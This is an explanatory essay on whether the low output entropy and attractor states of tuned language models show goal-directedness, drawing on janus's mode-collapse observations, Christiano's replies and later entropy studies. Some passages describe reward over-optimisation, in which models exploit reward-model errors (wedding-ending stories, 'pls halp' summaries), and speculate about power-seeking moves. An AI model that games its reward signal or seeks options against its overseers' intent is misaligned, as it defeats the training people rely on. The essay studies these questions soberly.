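# Do Low Output Entropy and Attractor States Show That a Language Model Is Goal-Directed?

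## Entropy, mode collapse, attractors and goals

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Tuning usually makes the model's answers more alike. A tuned model asked the same question ten times may give nearly the same reply each time, and one asked repeatedly for a random number may keep giving the same number. Some tuned models also drift back to one phrase or topic after a user has steered the text elsewhere.

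In 2022, people working on AI safety began to disagree about how to interpret this behaviour. Some thought it looked more like the behaviour of a goal-directed agent than that of a text predictor. Others saw only a side effect of training, or a model predicting one narrow character instead of many. Much of the field's older theory is about machines that pursue goals, so it matters whether that theory applies to a model whose answers have become less varied.

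### Next-token distributions and temperature

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. To write a passage, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

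Sampling means picking the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. How much the results vary depends on the shape of the distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) contrasts contexts where tens or hundreds of words would be reasonable with contexts where one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. It also shows that the rule for picking tokens matters. When the researchers had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had not been fine-tuned, search for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one, it fell into loops and in one case printed the name of a Mexican university over and over. For the vast majority of phrases tested, each repetition raised the probability of another. Repetitive output therefore doesn't prove that a model has been fine-tuned.

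Temperature is a setting that divides every score by a number t before the softmax. A value of t below one sharpens the distribution, and a value above one flattens it. In a worked example in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the text so far is "the quick brown" and the four remaining candidates are "fox" at 41.8%, "dog" at 24.1%, "cube" at 17.9% and the Chinese word for fox at 16.2%. Halving the temperature is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling, which raises "fox" to 60% and lowers the Chinese word to 9%. Doubling the original temperature changes them to about 33% and 20%. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, and it cannot make an even distribution uneven, because equal scores stay equal when divided by the same number.

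### Entropy

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Claude Shannon (1948) defined it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible result and the sum runs over all of them. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Entropy is zero only when one result is certain. For n possible results, it is highest, at log n, when all are equally likely, and any shift towards equal probabilities raises it.

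Suppose someone asks a model for a whole number from 0 to 100. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. Now suppose one number has a 70% probability and the other hundred share the remaining 30% evenly. Shannon's rule lets us calculate the entropy by splitting the choice into two stages. The first stage is whether the model picks the favourite, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The second stage, which happens only 30% of the time, is an even choice among the other hundred numbers. That choice has an entropy of 6.64 bits, so it adds 30% of 6.64, or 1.99 bits. The total is about 2.87 bits, less than half the original entropy, although every number is still possible.

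Token entropy is the entropy of a model's probability distribution over the next token. For the four candidates after "the quick brown", it is 1.89 bits out of a possible 2, and halving the temperature lowers it to 1.57. Because token entropy depends on temperature, comparing it between two models means little unless both use the same temperature.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Training penalises the model more when it gave less probability to the token that actually came next. If half of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one word and half with another, the model minimises its average penalty by giving each word 50%. A good base model is therefore about as uncertain as its data warrant, and a confident preference for one number out of 101 would be an error unless the people who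 wrote its training text shared that preference.

Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts how the other post-training methods grew around reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard form of RLHF comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model was still learning to predict text, but from a much smaller and more uniform body of it.

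Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a separate network, the reward model, to score each answer with a single number, higher for answers that people ranked higher. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers would earn higher scores. Each round consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score, so the training did not take into account how an answer might have affected a longer conversation.

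A reward model only estimates what people like. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models picked the answer preferred by labellers whose judgements they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while two of the training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward over-optimisation happens when developers train a model so hard against such an estimate that it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

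The usual guard against this is the KL penalty, which penalizes the tuned model for moving away from a reference, typically the model before post-training. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Ouyang and colleagues measured the divergence from their supervised model and applied the penalty at every token. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) mentions that the penalty also helps preserve the model's command of language. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026), the whole objective is the average reward minus the divergence times a multiplier between zero and one.

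In the example of the 101 numbers, if the reference distribution is uniform, the divergence equals the drop in entropy, which is 6.66 less 2.87, or about 3.8 bits. Training will settle on the 70% favourite only if the gain in reward is at least those 3.8 bits times the multiplier the developers have set. If the multiplier is small, a slight gain in reward is enough.

### Mode collapse, attractors and two kinds of entropy

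Distributional sharpening is the concentration of probability on fewer outputs, whatever its cause. Mode collapse is sharpening so strong that most plausible outputs almost disappear. The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, borrowed the phrase from work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of generative models that often end up producing only a few kinds of output. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* lists some of the side effects in language models, including poor random numbers, a tendency to rhyme in poems that should not rhyme, and a lost ability to stand in for a varied population in simulated surveys. Gwern suggests that developers tolerate these effects because the default answer usually gets better and the loss of variety is visible only across a large collection of answers.

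The number example suggests that mode collapse is different from a low temperature. No temperature setting can turn an even distribution over 101 numbers into one with a 70% favourite. A base model that slightly favoured 42 would favour it more strongly at a lower temperature, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the tuned model that janus studied, most often gave 97 in reply to the same prompt. Post-training can change which outputs are most likely, as well as how much more likely they are than the others.

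An attractor is a state that text or conversation returns to from many starting points and after a disturbance. The term comes from dynamical systems, where the textbook example is a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released and however it is nudged on the way. To look for an attractor in a language model, a researcher changes some words in the middle of an answer, lets the model continue from there, and checks whether the text returns to the same ending. Low entropy at each token is not enough to show that an attractor exists, because changing one word could still send the text permanently in a new direction, with entropy remaining low at every step.

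This is one reason to distinguish token entropy from outcome entropy, which is the uncertainty over where whole responses or episodes end up, regardless of wording. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose that a model opens its answer with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that every later word is practically certain. The average token entropy over a long answer is close to zero, yet whether the answer is yes or no is as uncertain as it could be. Low token entropy also adds up over a long reply. At a tenth of a bit per token, a 500-token reply has 50 bits of entropy in total, equivalent to a choice among about a million billion equally likely replies.

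Conversely, a model's text can vary while its outcome stays the same. janus retells a story from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. People there accidentally over-optimised a model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and afterwards its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, though at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The evidence is second-hand, and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction, but it illustrates low outcome entropy with varied wording. Measuring outcome entropy, unlike token entropy, requires someone to decide which endings count as the same.

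### Predictors, goal-directed policies and the question of 2022

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response, so every language model is a policy, including base models, and the word implies nothing about goals. The dispute is about two narrower terms. A predictor is a system whose outputs are best explained as estimates of what text would come next. A goal-directed policy chooses outputs because of their outcomes, and its choices change when those outcomes or their causes change.

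Suppose a shop's chatbot ends every message by offering a discount. A predictor would do this because similar messages from similar speakers tend to end that way. A goal-directed chatbot would do it because offers lead to sales, and we would expect it to stop once offers no longer led to sales and it could detect the change. Before that change, the two chatbots could produce identical transcripts.

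The question arose in 2022 because existing theory fitted base models badly. Safety writing of the 2010s had mostly debated three designs: agents that act on their own towards an objective, genies that carry out commands, and oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how janus argued in September 2022 that models such as GPT are none of these. Janus called a base model a simulator, which continues whatever situation the prompt sets up, whether the result includes a scheming character, a foolish one or a weather report. Any goals belong to the characters in the text, and the model relates to them roughly as the laws of physics relate to people. Two samples from the same prompt can describe incompatible worlds, which would be odd behaviour for a single agent with a settled aim. Tuned models behaved differently. In November 2022 janus wrote that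 text-davinci-002, in its collapsed state, "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but added that the significance of this was unclear. A later correction reported credible evidence that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, only some related method.

Others have since drawn, or criticised, a stronger conclusion than janus did. It takes three steps:

1. Post-training narrows a model's outputs to a few of the many that would make sense.
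2. Narrowing of this kind resembles optimisation, which also takes a wide range of starting points to a small range of results.
3. So the model is pursuing something, and the favourite answer or recurring topic shows what.

Anyone who can sample from a model before and after tuning can check whether its outputs have narrowed. The resemblance to optimisation is harder to assess, because the training algorithm searched for outputs that score well, and the model may only repeat what that search found without searching itself. To conclude that the model is goal-directed is to claim that it produces its outputs because of where they lead. But we would expect a wedding at the end of every story equally from a model that steers towards weddings and from one that has learned that stories end that way.

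## The case that a narrowed model resembles an agent

In 2022, janus noticed that text-davinci-002 kept reaching the same ending from prompts unlike anything OpenAI was likely to have tuned it on, and often reached it again after somebody had rewritten part of the text along the way. Repetition alone would not have suggested an agent, since even GPT-2 fell into loops. Two years later, a group of academic researchers reached a related view by a different route. They argued that a system that acts over many steps has to make its own future predictable, so we should expect a loss of variety when developers turn a predictor into something that acts.

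### What janus observed

janus did the work for *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which came out on 8 November 2022, at the AI safety company Conjecture. One of its examples is the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered almost identically every time: there is no one answer to this question, and each person must decide whether to believe that bugs are real. The model gave most of these words very high probabilities, often above 99%. Other questions of the same kind, such as "Are AIs real?", drew nearly the same template. janus first suspected an overlearned habit. The tuning data probably contained careful answers to controversial questions, written so as to alienate nobody, and a question about the reality of bugs might look enough like one of those to set off the stock reply.

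The next example made janus doubt that guess. janus was trying to get the model to write a greentext, a 4chan story told in short, clipped lines, usually by an anonymous narrator called "anon". Here anon was the attorney whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had supposedly hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. In sample after sample, anon left when the story had barely begun. Restarting from a slightly later line gave essentially the same continuation, with small differences such as whether the Google employee was "disappointed" or "relieved". OpenAI is unlikely to have tuned the model on stories about chatbots seeking legal representation, let alone ones that end in an anticlimax. janus concluded that the collapse itself was carrying over to situations far from the tuning data.

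janus set this against davinci, the original GPT-3 model, whose continuations of a story branch into the many incompatible worlds expected of a simulator. text-davinci-002 gave almost no probability to most continuations that a reader would accept, even ones that met OpenAI's own standards of accuracy and harmlessness, and put nearly all of it on one highly specific outcome. This is what prompted the comparison with a goal-directed agent, which janus made in terms of the "type signature" of the model's behaviour. In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. A simulator takes a prompt and returns a spread of possible futures, whereas an agent takes a situation and returns the move that leads to the future it is after. The comparison is about the shape of the behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. The post had originally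 included sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments, but janus moved them to another draft and published only the observations.

Random numbers are a clearer test than the stories because everyone agrees on what a correct answer would look like. Depending on the prompt, text-davinci-002 put between about 10% and about 70% of the probability on its top choice, which was usually 97, 33 or 42 when the range was 0 to 100. Rewording the prompt slightly rarely changed the top choice, though it could reorder the numbers below it. People are bad at inventing random numbers, so a good predictor of human text should show some bias too. To remove this source of bias, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker reports the roll of a fair die, and the tuned model favoured the highest number. Its ranking of the numbers seemed uncorrelated with davinci's or with that of code-davinci-002, which janus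 thought was the model text-davinci-002 was actually tuned from. Davinci and code-davinci-002 made very similar number predictions despite their differences, but a comparatively small amount of tuning had replaced the old ranking with a new one.

### Raising the temperature

Several people told janus that the collapse was just a lower effective temperature. If they were right, raising the sampling temperature would reverse it. A model that behaved exactly like its base model at temperature 0.5 would, when sampled at temperature 2, match the base model at temperature 1, because the two settings multiply to 1.

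janus tried it on "Are bugs real?". A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon degenerated into word salad, yet until the first nonsense word derailed it, each answer still ran close to the familiar template. This combination is hard to square with the idea of a lower temperature. If tuning had only sharpened the base distribution, even by a factor of ten, it would have suppressed the nonsense words along with everything else, and the text at 1.9 would still read sensibly.

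Raising the temperature can make a model produce mostly its template or nonsense, with few sensible alternatives. Suppose the template's next word has 99% of the probability, twenty reasonable alternatives share most of the remaining 1%, and the other 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary share 0.01%. Temperature 2 replaces every probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. The template's word falls to about 27%, the reasonable alternatives rise to about 12% in total, and the nonsense tokens rise to about 61%. The nonsense tokens' combined share rises most because there are so many of them.

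janus also considered removing or downweighting any extremely likely token and rescaling the rest. That fails in general because the most likely token is often the only correct one, for instance when it is the second half of a word. Someone applying the fix would have to know where the model's confidence was warranted, and that is most of what a language model learns in the first place. How sharp a distribution is at each point carries information about the world, and janus argued that tuning had corrupted some of it. Most of the likeliest words were still reasonable ones, so the damage seemed to lie more in the sizes of the probabilities than in a wholesale scrambling of their order.

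These findings don't require the model to be an agent, but they do rule out the simplest explanation without agency, that the tuned model is the base model with one setting changed.

### Edited answers that return to the template

The comparison with an agent draws most on experiments in which janus took the finished temperature-0 answer to a version of the bugs question and edited it.

In the mildest edit, janus changed the end of "There is no one answer to this question since there" to "since bugs". The model completed the new sentence grammatically and reached nearly the same ending as before, that it is up to each individual to decide. A heavier edit inserted the claim that some people believe in bugs because they naively take mere shadows to be substance. The continuation made sense after that claim, and its final sentence matched the original word for word. janus describes a general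 pattern in which the text departs from the template only as long as it must to stay coherent, then returns to it. The model remained very confident during these departures. After another edit, however, it did not return to the usual ending and wrote that bugs are probably real, still with high confidence on nearly every word.

In its strongest form, the argument from these edits is that a memorised string would not behave this way. An interrupted recording either stops or continues unchanged. The model's output adapted to the edits but kept heading for the same destination, much as a person walking home takes another route when a road is closed. janus had found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

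The edits are limited evidence. The published examples are a few changes to one question, all continued at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token and small differences have less chance to grow. The statement about the base model reports what one experienced user had not come across, and janus did not present it as the result of a systematic search. The collapse also depended heavily on the form of the prompt. It was most common in question-and-answer formats and instructions, which were probably the formats OpenAI had tuned on, and wherever the prompt offered a pattern the model could copy. When janus had text-davinci-002 continue a Python session in which the program prints a random number, its output distribution was relatively flat, even flatter than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well.

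A different prompt could also move the model off a repetitive template that looked like ignorance. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and received variations on a few rectangles and curved lines. janus recognised the style of text-davinci-002 and supplied worked examples that described each letter in a different way, after which the model's descriptions were fairly accurate. If text-davinci-002 had a goal, it changed with the format of the request. That fits a collection of local habits better than a single fixed goal, although a goal could also depend on context.

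### The wedding parties

In OpenAI's over-optimised sentiment model, every prompt that Christiano and his colleagues tried fell into the same attractor, a wedding. With text-davinci-002, by contrast, dissimilar prompts fell into different attractors. janus suggested that tuning might first create many separate attractors, which then merge as developers optimise the model harder against its reward model.

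janus also read something into the section break that the model once inserted before starting an unrelated wedding story. The existing story limited what could plausibly come next, and a section break removed those limits. Alexander Turner and colleagues had defined power-seeking, in a technical sense, as moving towards situations from which a larger set of final states is reachable. On that definition the section break looked to janus like a possible example, since it opened up endings that the earlier text had ruled out. Theorists of goal-directed systems expect this kind of move from agents with very different goals, because having more options helps with almost any of them.

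janus made some predictions. The model should insert breaks more often when the opening offers no short, believable route to a wedding, for example when the prompt is unlike its training stories. Further optimisation should make the breaks more frequent, and other over-optimised models should do something similar. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI had not investigated the behaviour any further.

Christiano offered a simpler explanation, in which the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring continuation however the story began, and training led the model to produce one. text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts because its training favoured answers that met the particular request, and the best answer varies by request. On this account, the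 scoring fully explains the pull of weddings, without supposing that the model seeks them.

The two readings are compatible about where the model ends up, but they differ over the section break. janus treats the break as a move that gains options, which suggests some sensitivity to what a move makes possible later. On Christiano's account, the break only has to be a route that happened to score well during training. One observed instance is not enough to determine which it was. janus's first prediction does not cleanly distinguish the readings either, because the training prompts may well have included openings from which a break was the quickest way to a high score.

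Another example in the post makes the purposeful reading less plausible. In earlier work on summarisation, OpenAI researchers deliberately over-optimised a model against a reward model for summary quality. The sampled summaries all followed one template, which included the misspelling "postponees" and ended with "pls halp". As with the weddings, the model had converged on something narrow, but no one who wanted good summaries would write these. The obvious explanation is that the reward model mistakenly scored such summaries highly, and training reinforced them.

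### The correction about RLHF

janus published the correction separately on 19 November 2022, in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A clue that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 had been public since January, in a footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It mentions that the InstructGPT models available to customers came from the same human feedback data but from a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI's later documentation named the method FeedME. It consists of supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale, a company that labels training data, explained in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* that the next model, text-davinci-003, was the one that OpenAI trained with RLHF.

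The observations still hold after the correction, as janus pointed out, but one step in the reasoning does not. The model's behaviour was part of why janus was confident it had gone through RLHF. Its extreme and unwarranted confidence in a particular outcome seemed unlike a result of pretraining, and the attractors suggested that OpenAI had trained it on outcomes rather than one token at a time. But FeedME fine-tuning also trains a model to predict the next token of a fixed text. Human ratings determine which texts are included, and nobody scores the model's own answers during training. If this training can produce attractors, they are poor evidence that a model was trained on outcomes.

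Part of the inference could still hold. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and already had the attractors, fine-tuning may only have copied them, as commenters on the update suggested. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this. It would also weaken the comparison with an agent, because text-davinci-002, the model that prompted the comparison, would be imitating text that an optimised model had produced.

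In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained successor, did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, they found no consistent tendency for the base model to have the highest entropy. They also gave the untuned davinci an early part of the greentext and sampled ten continuations at temperature 0.3. Anon left in six of them, and three more fell into loops. The story itself may therefore explain much of anon's departure, since by that point the attorney is telling Lemoine that machines have no rights. The low temperature makes the comparison imperfect, because janus's puzzle was partly about how uniform the tuned model's stories were. But the result weakens the claim that tuning introduced a destination that the base model did not have.

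Gwern disagreed in a reply below the same post. After many hours of generating poetry, Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the models, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, and suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. Poems can differ in every word and still be the same sort of poem. One of the researchers had tried to capture this similarity by comparing numerical representations of whole answers, but gave up when the method put similar answers far apart. The disagreement was left unresolved because the entropy measurements may miss the effect, and nobody had measured it in a way that could test Gwern's strong impression.

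### Predictability as a requirement for acting

The academic version of the argument starts from a loss of skill at prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calls base models "world models" because their training teaches them to estimate what might come next in any document, and RLHF-tuned models "agent models" because developers adapt them to complete tasks for users. The paper examines whether a model that has become good at acting is still good at predicting.

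Researchers measured the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo, two openly available base models, and of tuned versions of each on nine collections of text. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of ten means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising on web pages and scientific papers, but it was also true on instructions and assistant conversations, the kind of text closest to what developers had tuned them for. Further training on the test domains did not close the gap, so tuning had not merely hidden the ability to predict, or at least the ability was not easy to restore.

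A second measurement showed that the tuned models were extremely confident only on their own output. On text they had written themselves, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. This supports the comparison with an agent somewhat better than a general drop in entropy would, because a person following a plan is sure of their own next few steps but no surer than anyone else about what a stranger will do. However, one would also expect this pattern from a training method in which the model learns mostly from text it has just generated.

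Li and colleagues then looked for structure in the narrowing by sampling 100 answers from a base model and 100 from a tuned one for each of 80 short prompts. They restricted the base model to a smaller pool of likely tokens so that the two sets contained a similar variety of short phrases. The tuned models still reused long passages far more. On average, the most common phrase of about ten words (measured in tokens) appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a passage about a sentence long.

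To see where the shared passages fell, the researchers aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in the alignment in at least a fifth of the answers. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the tuned model gave answers that shared several such spans, word for word and in the same order, with varied text in between. The base model's answers had none. The tuned model's answers overlapped most at the beginning and again near the end, diverging in between. janus had produced the same pattern by editing a single answer by hand, and here it appeared without editing across many prompts and openly available models.

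The researchers call the anchor spans an implicit blueprint and describe the tuned models as thinking ahead. To test this more directly, they trained a linear classifier on a tuned model's internal activations to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one. It did better than the same classifier trained on a base model. This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, the tuned model's text is more predictable to begin with. A tuned model might look no further ahead than its base model and just put more weight on whichever continuation it finds. The classifier also predicted the tuned model's text from the base model's activations better than it predicted the base model's text from the tuned model's activations. This suggests that the tuned model's behaviour is roughly a subset of what the base model could already do.

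#### Why an agent would limit its own randomness

The argument for a fundamental trade-off is theoretical. A prompt almost never specifies everything about a document, so a base model fills in the rest by sampling. The model conditions on every token it has sampled, so one incoherent word can make the rest of the text less coherent. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being such an error, a 1,000-token text would contain at least one about 63% of the time. In real text, each error makes others more likely, so Li and colleagues expect the true rate to be higher.

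They put the general point in the language of reinforcement learning, using the Bellman equation for the value of a situation s:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here a is an action, R is the immediate reward, γ is a number between zero and one that discounts later rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. If P is the same for every action, the agent's choice cannot affect the future, so planning is pointless. An agent that can pick its next situation outright can do at least as well as any agent that can reach the same situations but has less control over which one it enters. For example, suppose a text can end in either a good answer worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. A writer who can choose the ending gets 1, compared with an average of 0.5 for a writer who tosses a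 coin.

A language model that acts by sampling makes a random choice at every token, and the randomness comes from its own output distribution. Li and colleagues propose that reinforcement training pushes a model away from places where the base model's entropy is high, since it is hard to plan past them, and towards passages that have scored well before and from which it can reliably predict its own continuation. These anchor spans would then set a minimum quality for a long answer. The researchers expect a similar result from other ways of adapting a next-token predictor. They think some conflict between acting and predicting is unavoidable for a model of fixed size, because a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty of the text it models, while an agent has to remove uncertainty about its own future.

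This argument is better than the one from resemblance because it gives a reason why pursuing goals would produce narrow output. But even if effective agents must be predictable to themselves, something predictable to itself, such as a music box, need not be an effective agent. Li and colleagues do not claim that it is. They write that they found some evidence of planning, which supports a notion of "agentiveness", but they warn against treating tuned models as well-informed agents. They also studied few models, all tuned in broadly similar ways, and lacked the resources to repeat the tuning with different random seeds.

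### Later measurements

Holtzman, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since returned to the subject with new colleagues and a different emphasis. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. It is B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole output in nats and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 6 means that the next token is on average as uncertain as the roll of a fair six-sided die.

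On the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, at temperature 1, tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, in one case from 12 to 1.2 (about 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token). The base models also narrowed as they wrote, but they started from a higher branching factor. The researchers replaced the beginnings of texts in controlled experiments and concluded that this narrowing during writing comes largely from a model conditioning on its own output, whatever the task, and is separate from the effect of tuning. Inserting unexpected text temporarily raised the branching factor again.

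Yang and colleagues then gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, such as "Sure", and the base models' branching factor dropped quickly. They hypothesize that tuning does not fundamentally change how a model behaves and mostly steers it towards words that open low-entropy paths already present in the base model. The chapter on the subject in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) still attributes the tuned models' stability to the way tuning concentrates probability early in the answer.

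If that is right, it undercuts janus's suspicion that base and tuned models differ algorithmically, because a model that needs only the word "Sure" to become narrow has not acquired a new mechanism for pursuing outcomes. But the branching factor measures how many ways the text could continue, not where those continuations lead, so a base model that has started with "Sure" could be equally narrow and still end up somewhere else. The inference also has to be reconciled with the 2024 finding that further training did not restore a tuned model's ability to predict ordinary text. Both could be true if the base model already contains the tuned model's behavior and the tuned model has lost much of the rest.

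In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks where narrowness is a handicap. They found that tuned models favour 7 when asked for a random number, and that in games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek they become almost fully predictable in some situations. Models that scored better on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

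The games show a limit of the theoretical argument. An agent benefits from controlling its future when its surroundings are indifferent to it, like a blank page, but it needs to be unpredictable against an opponent who is trying to guess its next move. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each option at random a third of the time, and an opponent who notices that a player always chooses rock can win every round. An agent that limited its randomness to get better results would stop doing so here. The tuned models stayed narrow even though it made them lose. This is easier to explain if the narrowness is a general by-product of tuning than if it serves a goal the model is pursuing.

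## The case that narrowing is what preference training does

The simplest explanation for why tuned models keep losing at rock-paper-scissors is that training taught them to settle on one good reply to each request. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, argued along these lines in reply to janus. He agreed that text-davinci-002 had lost entropy on many kinds of task and that raising the temperature would not restore it, as janus's tests had found. But he thought that OpenAI had intended the loss, and that janus's further claims about what tuning does to a model relied on unrepresentative examples or had no supporting data. Christiano did worry that an agent selected for high reward might take harmful actions to get it, but he didn't think a drop in entropy was evidence of that.

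### One best answer instead of a sample

Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model puts the probability at 80%. If the model samples from possible continuations, it will say "Yes" about 80% of the time and "No" the rest. According to Christiano, OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to say "Probably" every time.

The entropy of the reply then falls from 0.72 bits to zero, but the user learns more, because a lone "Yes" doesn't show how sure the model was. Sampling also makes the answers less accurate. If such claims are true 80% of the time, a model that samples is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that always says "Yes" is right 80% of the time.

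People who used base models already made this trade by hand when they lowered the temperature to get more sensible text and put up with the resulting loops. Christiano suspected that much of what a model learns during fine-tuning is to stick to its temperature-zero answer wherever it can, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. The effect would be close to multiplying the model's scores by a constant before the softmax. He thought this habit would carry over to unfamiliar prompts, as scaled-up scores would, because neither depends on the subject. He also thought tuning must do something slightly more sophisticated, because tuned models avoid some of the failures that base models show at temperature zero.

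In the more recent *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found this behaviour in GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model. They told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. The model had evidently processed the instruction, but it gave the more likely answer instead of sampling. On some tests its top answer was more than a million times as likely as the second. The researchers calculated that restoring a 70/30 split from there would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

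In this case the user had asked for a sample, so the habit produced the wrong behaviour. The habit also can't fully explain the narrowing, because some requests have no most likely answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

### What a reward for single answers leaves out

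A reward model scores one answer at a time, and the training algorithm tries to raise the average score. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives answer x and r(x) is the score of that answer, the average is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x)

If a user asks for a coin toss and the reward model gives both "heads" and "tails" a score of 1, a model that always says "heads" earns the same average reward as one that says each half the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applies this reasoning to maths problems with several correct solutions. Its proposition is that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct solution, but the proof only shows that every way of dividing the probability among correct solutions earns the same reward. Expected reward does nothing to preserve variety among equally good answers, but something else must remove that variety.

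A tiny difference in scores is enough to narrow the output. If "heads" scores 1.001, the best policy under this objective is to say "heads" every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly and the algorithm tried every possible text during training, the best policy would still be to produce only the single highest-scoring text.

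Christiano saw this as a real limitation of RLHF. The reward depends on the prompt and the answer but can't depend on how often the model gives that answer, which people care about because many copies of a model are answering at once. He thought a model might still learn to randomise sensibly in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more human ratings to do so. He wanted OpenAI to fix the problem. Gwern pointed out that if one knock-knock joke scores slightly higher than the others, nothing in standard RLHF discourages a model from telling it to every user who asks. Gwern also cited an experiment in which 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the 1,008 that ChatGPT generated.

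The people who write and rate the training answers face the same difficulty. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked what a labeller should write when a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10. Any single number is a fine answer, but a model that learns to always give that number has learned the wrong thing. He thought every prompt with more than one good answer had the same problem, though less obviously.

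### The best policy under a KL penalty

In practice developers rarely maximise reward alone. With a KL penalty, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / p₀(x) )

where p₀ is the distribution of the reference model, here the base model, and β is the multiplier that the developers choose. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. Subtracting the divergence amounts to adding the entropy of p and the average of ln p₀(x). The objective therefore favours variety, but it also favours answers that the base model already considered likely.

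This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak and colleagues used in their argument. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Start with a candidate policy:

p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

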